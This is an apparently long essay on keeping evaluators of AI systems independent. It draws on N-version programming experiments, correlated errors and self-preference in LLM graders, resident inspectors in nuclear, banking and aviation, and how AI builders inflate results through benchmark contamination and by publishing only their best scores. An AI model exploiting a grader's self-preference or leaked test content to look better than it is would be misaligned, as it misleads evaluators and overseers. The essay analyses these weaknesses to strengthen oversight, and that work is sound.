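N-version programming prompted interest in this question. In this technique, separate teams write the same program, and the finished system runs every version and follows the majority. It is most valuable if the versions fail independently, meaning that when one version fails on an input, another is no more likely to fail on it. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in a 1984 experiment and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

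Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

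Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teacher or classroom could not explain them.

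Some of these faults were easy to understand afterwards. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Another shared fault involved three points on a line. From one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

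Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that the programs were small, that the students had worked too casually and that the testing was inadequate. They said a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

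Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also cite a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics had taken part. That study used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently.

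Their results still show a benefit from N-version programming, and they never claimed it was useless. A single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed in about 40, a reduction of around 94 percent. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million cases. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about forty.

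Engineers cannot check the assumption of independence where they most need it. US aviation rules allow critical aircraft systems at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at this level of reliability.

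The reply also mentions a study of testing, which is closer to an evaluator's work than programming is. Shimeall and Leveson compared ways of finding faults in eight versions of a program, and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind coincident failures. Knight and Leveson think this makes sense because people who write tests are liable to make the same mistakes as the programmers. For example, a tester who never considers that three points can line up in two ways will not write a test for the second way.

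The experiment shows that people can share blind spots without any contact, since the students worked separately and some were 3,000 miles apart. For the same reason, it does not measure the harm done by watching a system being built. An evaluator who sits through the design meetings probably shares more blind spots with the builders, but no experiment seems to measure how many more.

### How much a shared blind spot costs

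Suppose two reviewers look for a fault, and each has probability *p* of missing it. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss the fault is

*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both reviewers would miss a fault if their misses were unrelated, and the second is how much their shared blind spots add to it. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, both miss 1 percent when *r* is 0 and 3.7 percent when *r* is 0.3.

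| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, *r* = 0 | Both miss, *r* = 0.1 | Both miss, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of faults | 9% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| 10% of faults | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% of faults | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% |

Correlation between reviewers' misses raises the chance of a joint miss proportionally more when the reviewers are good. If each reviewer has a miss rate of 30 percent, a correlation of 0.3 makes a joint miss 1.7 times as likely as it would be if their misses were independent. With a miss rate of 1 percent, the same correlation makes it about 31 times as likely.

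The same arithmetic can weigh access against distance, with the builder as the first reviewer and the evaluator as the second. Suppose the builder overlooks 10 percent of faults and an evaluator who works closely with the builder also misses 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. The close evaluator then misses *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), or 37 percent, of the faults the builder overlooked. An outsider whose misses are uncorrelated with the builder's could miss 37 percent of all faults and still catch as many of those the builder overlooked. If lack of access made the outsider miss half of all faults, the close evaluator would be the better choice.

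These figures are only illustrative, because *r* is unknown for real safety evaluators. But they suggest that the total number of faults an evaluator finds is a poor measure of her value. The number she finds that the builder missed is more useful.

### AI models that evaluate other models

AI developers often use one language model to grade another's output, because there is far too much of it for people to read. These graders have no social ties to the builder's staff, but they can share a lot of training data with the model they grade, and sometimes they are the same model. The grader's mistakes may therefore be highly correlated with those of the model it grades.

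*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI systems in place of students. The study used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the initial tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Some programs failed on the same cases even though they were written in different languages with different companies' tools.

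Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause their students' shared faults. If Ron and colleagues are right, a clearer specification might reduce the correlation between errors, but adding more models would not.

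Using several models helps more than using one model several times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure fell below 30 percent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt style.

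Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence outside programming in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A developer that switches to a more capable grader may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence.

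Models also tend to favour their own output, which researchers call self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could pick out its own text nearly three times in four, and that training models to recognise their own writing better made them favour it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled the grader's own, even after allowing for differences in ability.

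Self-preference is not always a bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming that had known answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer them. Having the model reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this problem. Cases where a model prefers its own wrong answer are the most worrying for safety evaluation, because a grader adds little protection by approving correct work.

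A developer that uses its own model to grade that model's work should therefore expect the grader to miss many of the faults it missed the first time. Suppose the model misses 10 percent of faults, and the correlation between its misses and a second copy's is 0.7 (a guess). The second copy would then miss 73 percent of the faults that the first missed. Further copies would add little. Telling a copy to act as a hostile critic may help somewhat, but Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt made little difference to the benefit of voting, at least when models were writing code. Another company's model would probably be a better grader, although it would share some of the errors.

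Overall accuracy is a misleading way to choose a grader, because a model can catch 90 percent of the faults in a standard benchmark and still approve most of its own mistakes. A developer could get a more useful figure by having human experts find faults the model overlooked and counting how many the grader catches. For some work, the developer can also run the program and compare the result with a known answer, which avoids the grader's assumptions unless the same model wrote the tests.

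## How have other industries kept resident inspectors independent?

Nuclear, banking and aviation regulators all rely on inspectors who work on the premises of the companies they inspect. The US nuclear and banking regulators employ these inspectors themselves and restrict their investments, later jobs and time at one site. The aviation regulator delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's staff, whose managers have sometimes pressed them for approvals. In all three industries, some of the best-documented failures occurred when the regulator's managers softened or overruled their own staff's findings.

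### Nuclear power: inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, began stationing inspectors at them in 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, much of that reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

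A resident inspector is an NRC employee who works full time at one site. Federal regulations require the operator to give her an office and the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee, and forbid plant staff from warning one another that she is coming. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, lists 119 residents at 57 locations. The NRC still expects to keep at least two at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). But since 2025 it has cut inspection hours by steering inspectors towards the minimum number of checks under each procedure.

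The operators ultimately pay for most of this. The NRC must recover as much of its budget as practicable through fees on the companies it regulates, according to NRC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2025). But an operator cannot choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report, so the fees give inspectors little reason to please it.

The NRC also bars certain employees from owning shares in nuclear companies on a list it publishes each year. In one recent year, 11 employees reported owning such shares. In the investigations it has completed, the inspector general found no evidence that they had played a substantial part in matters involving those companies, and the NRC made them sell the shares. All 11 reported themselves, so nobody knows how many others owned such shares without reporting them.

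Social ties are harder to list. Hanson (2025) points out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that residents live in the communities around their plants. They may well meet plant staff outside work. The NRC's manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as carrying out inspections and conducting personal and work relationships without partiality or antagonism towards the operator. Supervisors judge this from patterns of behaviour, such as whether an inspector checks what the operator tells her. They must watch each inspector at work once a year if practicable, and record her objectivity in her annual review.

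The NRC punishes inspectors who accept outright favours. GAO describes a regional inspector who accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. The NRC suspended the inspector for 30 days without pay and barred them from further inspections of that utility's plant.

Residents must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary assignments elsewhere. One said, for example, that it is difficult for someone who sees only one plant to judge whether it is clean enough.

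### How long a nuclear inspector should stay

Congress worried early on that frequent contact with plant staff would cost residents their objectivity, according to the NRC (1999). One of the agency's answers was to limit how long a resident could stay at a site. The limit was originally three years, and the NRC has since raised it three times:

- In 1981 it went to five years. The NRC argued that objectivity had not been a problem, and that posting two or more residents at many sites reduced the risk.
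- In 1998 it went to seven. The NRC (1998) cited the "realities of the budget situation".
- In September 2025 it went to ten. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the reason as continued difficulty in filling the posts.

There is a good case that short limits reduce expertise. GAO reported that a forced move would cost a resident about $7,700 out of pocket on average, and that the NRC had not yet enforced its five-year limit because it feared many residents would resign. When the NRC had earlier begun reassigning regional inspectors to plant sites, the yearly loss rate among reactor operations inspectors rose from 3.5 percent to 17 percent. Later, under the five-year limit, the NRC (1997) found that residents were less experienced on average than in the past and that attrition had risen in each of the previous four years, although the limit may not have been the cause.

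New residents also had a lot to learn, because US plants of that period had no standard design. Residents generally told GAO that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a site, which is 20 to 40 percent of a five-year posting and 10 to 20 percent of a ten-year one. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, and that these led them to deeper problems.

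The evidence that long postings do no harm is much weaker. GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them, partly because the NRC had not found a significant problem with objectivity, but GAO noted that the NRC had only limited means of testing for one. The *Benchmarking* comparison has a similar weakness. Most Department of Energy site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its limit on posting length in 2022 to keep posts filled. The NRC reports that none of the other agencies was concerned about objectivity, but an agency that doesn't measure objectivity is unlikely to notice a decline.

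The new ten-year limit probably won't produce better evidence, because the Commission has ordered a later review only of its effect on recruitment and retention. The NRC also tracks a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". It received the worst rating in 2025, which the NRC blamed on a government shutdown. The name suggests that it records whether inspectors have worked at other sites, which is easier to count than whether their judgement has changed.

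The limit also applies to each posting, not to an inspector's total contact with a company. In 2024 the NRC revised its guidance to let senior managers send a resident back to the same facility for another tour, even without a different assignment in between. The inspector general's office looked into a complaint about a resident who had completed a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and then taken a post at the neighbouring plant, run by the same company. The office found that the posting broke no rule, but that the agency's guidance on tours and objectivity was inconsistent.

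### When the inspectors' managers are the problem

Tour limits do not stop managers from giving way to a company. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The resident inspectors had not recognised the warning signs. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The inspector general concluded that the agency allowed the delay in large part to spare the operator expense.

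In a smaller case in August 2019, NRC managers privately discussed the agency's research on a type of electrical explosion that can start fires in nuclear plants with industry representatives. The representatives asked the NRC to stop its experiments, and a manager did so the same day. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had not properly documented such contacts with industry, and that the contacts had influenced its decision. The manager said he shared the industry's doubts about the test procedures. But the NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, after spending about $377,000 on duplicated work.

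An inspector who correctly thinks her managers are too lenient with a plant may also look biased. Early NRC guidance, which GAO reprinted, listed signs that an inspector was responding objectively to incidents. They included generally agreeing with regional management about an event's significance and supporting management's final decisions.

### Banking: examiners inside the largest banks

Teams of government examiners oversee the largest US banks full time, often from offices inside the bank. Most work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or one of the Federal Reserve's regional Reserve Banks. Examiners can demand a bank's internal records and question its staff. An examiner who accepts a loan from a bank she examines commits a crime, with exceptions for ordinary credit cards and home mortgages. Agency rules also restrict examiners' ownership of bank shares. The lead examiner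 at a large bank generally leaves that post after about five years.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervision of banks had fallen short. Beim interviewed dozens of staff in 2009. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he concluded that the greatest obstacle to supervision was the New York Fed's culture, which had become too deferential to the banks. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened findings by pushing for consensus. The interviews can show that staff felt this pressure, but not how many findings it changed. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who would speak up, and to encourage them to do so.

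Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and was assigned to examine Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her seven months later. She says she lost her job because she refused to change her finding that Goldman lacked a firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. The New York Fed says it dismissed her purely for poor performance and rejects her allegations about the integrity of its supervision.

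Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published extracts in 2014. In one, her supervisor presses her to reconsider and disputes her view that Goldman had no such policy at all. Supervisors may properly challenge an examiner's findings, so the exchange is consistent with either account. A federal court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so the case did not settle why she was fired. The recordings resemble what Beim's interviewees had described, but Segarra chose which meetings to record and journalists chose which extracts to publish.

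The Federal Reserve had meanwhile started to move decisions about the largest banks away from the managers closest to them. From 2010, a committee led from Washington took charge of supervising these banks, and the New York Fed lost much of its authority over those in its own district. The New York Fed also reorganised its examination teams in 2011. The following year, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by one of its offices in the London Whale episode. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office and planned to examine it, but never did. The reorganisation was meant to improve supervision, but the inspector general found that it had left the examiners knowing much less about the office.

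An examiner may also go easy on a bank that might hire her. A 2004 law prohibits a senior examiner from accepting pay from a bank for one year after leaving her agency if she had broad responsibility for examining that bank for at least two months of her final year. An examiner who breaks the rule risks a fine and an industry ban of up to five years. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the restriction to more of its examiners.

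The rule covers only the bank the examiner supervised. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner joined Goldman, which was advising a bank he had supervised. He obtained confidential documents about that bank from a former colleague, and Goldman later paid $50 million to settle with New York State's financial regulator. Other laws prohibited the leak, but the case shows that an examiner's contacts can be valuable to a company the rule doesn't cover.

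### What bank examiners have that private AI evaluators lack

Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators who work in its offices to resident bank examiners. Both work among the people they judge, but the law gives a bank examiner several protections that a private evaluator does not have. One is that a bank cannot lawfully refuse an examiner the records she needs, whereas a private evaluator sees what the company has agreed to show. Reuters reports that the evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the model's architecture.

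A bank examiner's funding is also more secure. The Federal Reserve pays its examiners out of its own income and charges large banks for supervision under a formula the banks do not control. The Comptroller's office also charges the banks it supervises. This is effectively public funding, because a bank that dislikes its examiners cannot end their pay, even if the money came from banks.

The examiner's employer can also order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A private evaluator can criticise a company and may end the relationship, but it cannot order the company to do anything.

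The Federal Reserve is not fully separate from the banks. Commercial banks hold the shares of the New York Fed and elect six of its nine directors. Directors who represented the banks also helped choose its president until 2010, when Congress ended that role but left the rest of the structure in place.

A private evaluator may be freer to publish than a bank examiner. Bank examination reports are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a manager weakened a finding. METR, the nonprofit evaluator working inside Anthropic, can publish its findings subject to narrow redactions. Publishing may partly make up for METR's lack of legal power, but only if readers can put pressure on the company.

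### Aviation: Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' own employees approve much of the design on its behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. The practice is nearly universal among manufacturers, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

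Boeing's delegated staff, known as unit members, see much of what their colleagues see. But Boeing pays and promotes them, and they don't have to leave after a fixed term. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people held the role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Banning them from owning Boeing shares would do little to address the conflict of interest, because their salaries tie them to the company more closely than shares would.

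Sometimes an inspector also works on the product he inspects. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was responsible for running conformity tests on General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing the engines to pass them. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the delegated employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone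 had told the FAA.

The same report cites a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated staff, in which 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey asked about perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals were wrong. After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

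The FAA's own employees did not work for Boeing and had legal authority over it, but this did not always protect their judgements from Boeing's influence. The House investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", in the words of Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). In one case, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from an exploding engine, but their managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was unnecessary.

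Congress kept delegation but tightened its rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new unit member and assign its own staff to advise them. The act also protects unit members' right to speak directly to the FAA and penalises managers who interfere with their work. It set up an expert panel to review how manufacturers run the scheme.

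In its 2024 report, the panel credited Boeing with restructuring the management of its unit members in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But it also found that Boeing could still retaliate against them through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Employees across Boeing doubted that its wider safety reforms would last.

### Recusal, rotation, cooling-off and reporting lines

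Each of the four practices below deals with a different threat to independence, so one cannot simply replace another.

| Practice | Definition | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A person withdraws from a particular judgement because of a conflict of interest | Someone with shares in the builder, or a past role there, decides a matter that affects it | Loss of that person's knowledge, and delay if few others are qualified |
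| Rotation | The employer moves an evaluator away from a site or company after a fixed period, whether or not anyone doubts her | Loyalty, habit and fading attention | Relearning, relocation and resignations |
| Cooling-off | For a fixed period after leaving a post, a person may not work for the company she judged | Leniency in the hope of a job | Fewer recruits, and a delay for honest leavers too |
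| Separate reporting lines | The people who set an evaluator's pay and act on her findings have no responsibility for the builder's sales or schedule | Pressure from managers to approve | Slower decisions and more duplicated work |

Recusal works only if somebody knows about the conflict. The NRC learned about the forbidden shareholdings because 11 people reported themselves. Recusal also works poorly when a conflict affects every decision. A Boeing unit member could step aside from approving a part she had designed, but Boeing had an interest in every approval, so she could not step aside for that reason and still do her job.

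Researchers have measured rotation more often than the other practices, but none of the studies of factory, medical-device and restaurant inspectors tested a tour limit for nuclear inspectors. The choice between five, seven and ten years is therefore a matter of judgement, and the NRC has based its recent choices on money and staffing.

The best measurement of the effect of reporting lines comes from ordinary American banks, not the largest ones. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two groups judge the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The difference suggests that an examiner's employer affects her judgement even when both employers are public bodies with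 legal powers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reporting lines, because the agencies also differ in their resources and concern for the local economy.

There is less evidence for the one-year cooling-off rule. Its effect is hard to predict even in theory, because an examiner who hopes to work for a bank may be rigorous to impress it or lenient to please it. The rule also lasts only a year, so a bank can still reward a lenient examiner with a job afterwards.

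Separate reporting lines seem the most important of the four, since an evaluator whose pay depends on the builder is still open to pressure from it, however often her employer rotates her. But the separation has to extend above her first manager. The FAA's specialists and the New York Fed's examiners did not work for Boeing or Goldman, yet managers at both agencies could set their findings aside, often without anyone outside the agency knowing.

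## What goes wrong when builders learn what the evaluators will test?

Even a well-paid, well-protected and impartial inspector can get a misleading result if the company knows what she will check, as seems to have happened in Florida's restaurants. AI developers can go further and train a model on the test itself.

Builders get information about an evaluation in three main ways, all of which can happen without anyone intending to cheat. A builder may obtain the test's questions or answers. It may receive scores for many versions of its system and publish only the best score. Or it may see early results and change its conduct during the evaluation.

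### Leaked questions and answers

An evaluator who tests a model on 100 programming tasks wants to know how it would do on thousands of similar ones. If the model has already seen those 100, its score is a much less reliable guide to the rest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this contamination, and also counts cases where a model finds the answers by browsing the web during the test.

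The best-known dispute over access to test content concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, had mathematicians write new problems and kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI said that models such as GPT-4 scored below 2 percent. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25 percent. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark only after that announcement.

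In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the LessWrong forum, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about the funding. To keep the problems secret, they had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email about the problems or write them up in common online editors. They took these precautions while OpenAI, whose models the test would measure, already had most of the problems.

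Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, and OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the funder. Epoch AI had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

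Epoch AI was also preparing a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had written on LessWrong as if this set already existed and OpenAI had not seen it, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it. According to The Decoder, Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

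Giving a company the questions but not the solutions is only a partial safeguard, because a company with good mathematicians could work out the solutions. An evaluator who tests a model on the company's servers has to send the questions there, even without an agreement to share them.

OpenAI denied any misuse. In a statement reproduced by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, an OpenAI employee said the company downloaded FrontierMath long after it had frozen o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the final version. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train on the problems, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke it. If the employee's account is right, access to the problems did not inflate o3's score, but outsiders had only OpenAI's statements to rely on.

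A builder that promises not to train on a test can still use it to choose training methods, as several people in the LessWrong discussion pointed out. If it can run the test whenever it likes, it can try it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever methods raise the score. The test then shapes the final model even though none of its problems enter the training data. OpenAI says it did not use FrontierMath to guide o1 or o3, but the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training.

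Epoch AI conceded in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". It promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and name each benchmark's funders on release. These promises did not undo the original contract, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes a revision of June 2026, still lists OpenAI as having exclusive access to some of the problems.

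Test content can also leak without a contract. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, after engineers checked a larger existing collection. In each task, a model must fix a real bug in open-source software. The original fixes are public, and many developers train their models on public code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit from February of that year. The auditors used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, over up to 15 turns, to draw out details that could only have come from training. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. In one case, Gemini did so from little more than the task's ID.

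GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks, then reviewed the published examples by hand. The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many tasks each had seen or how many points this added to their scores.

The audit also found another problem, which made the leak more damaging. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved, and judged that 59.4 percent had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. A model that remembered the original fix could pass such a test even though a good programmer would fail it, so a higher score on the hardest tasks could partly reflect better recall. OpenAI stopped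 reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too.

### Picking the best of many scores

A builder can also gain an advantage without seeing a single question, if it can submit many versions of its system and choose which score to publish. Suppose it has 25 versions of a model, and each would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly. It submits them all to a test of 100 questions. Luck will move the scores around, with a standard error of

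√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the highest of 25 scores will on average be almost two standard errors above the true value. The builder can therefore expect its highest-scoring version to get about 60 percent, although the true value for every version is 50. On a fresh test, that version's expected score would be 50 percent.

| Versions submitted | Expected excess of the best score, 100 questions | Expected excess, 1,000 questions |
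|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

Longer tests reduce the excess considerably, and each additional version adds less to it than the one before. The table probably overstates the excess for very similar versions, because they tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the excess for 25 versions on the shorter test falls from 9.8 points to about 7.

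Researchers have argued over how much this happens on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of votes to calculate a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test several unreleased versions under false names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

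To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points or more either way, so chance could easily produce the gap between the identical copies. They also simulated the advantage of testing many versions, but the paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

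The site's operators disputed much of this. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they say the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. They add that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that when versions differ in quality, choosing the highest scorer partly means choosing a better model, which it describes as a legitimate use of a benchmark.

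The operators are right about the simulation, but their estimate depends on the number of votes. If the margins in the Cohere experiment are 95 percent intervals, the standard error was a little over 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high. That is less than in the researchers' simulations, but more than the gap between their two copies, which had four other models ranked between them.

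Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't stop a builder from choosing the version that best suits the site's voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the operators' criticism of Meta, which had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human judges. He thinks that letting companies hide their weaker scores encourages them to build for the leaderboard, and he was disappointed that the operators' reply did not address this.

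Each private test also gave the builder some of the visitors' requests, because the site sends them to the company whose model answers them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all requests. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators object that this benchmark uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

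The operators have since changed some of the rules. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing is preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A company that gets early access to the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. But companies may still test several unreleased versions, withdraw any of them and keep the results private. The researchers had asked the operators to publish every score and limit private versions to, for example, three at a time.

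### Early results in clinical trials

An evaluation that lasts for months also gives the builder a chance to act on partial results. Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. The company that makes a new drug usually sponsors the large trials of it. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, and someone has to check during the trial whether the drug is killing people or working so well that withholding it would be wrong.

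The sponsor does not do this itself. The usual arrangement in a large blinded trial gives each group only the information it needs:

| Group | What it sees during the trial | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and their doctors | The patient's own condition, but not which treatment the patient receives | Expectations can affect the care doctors give and the symptoms patients report |
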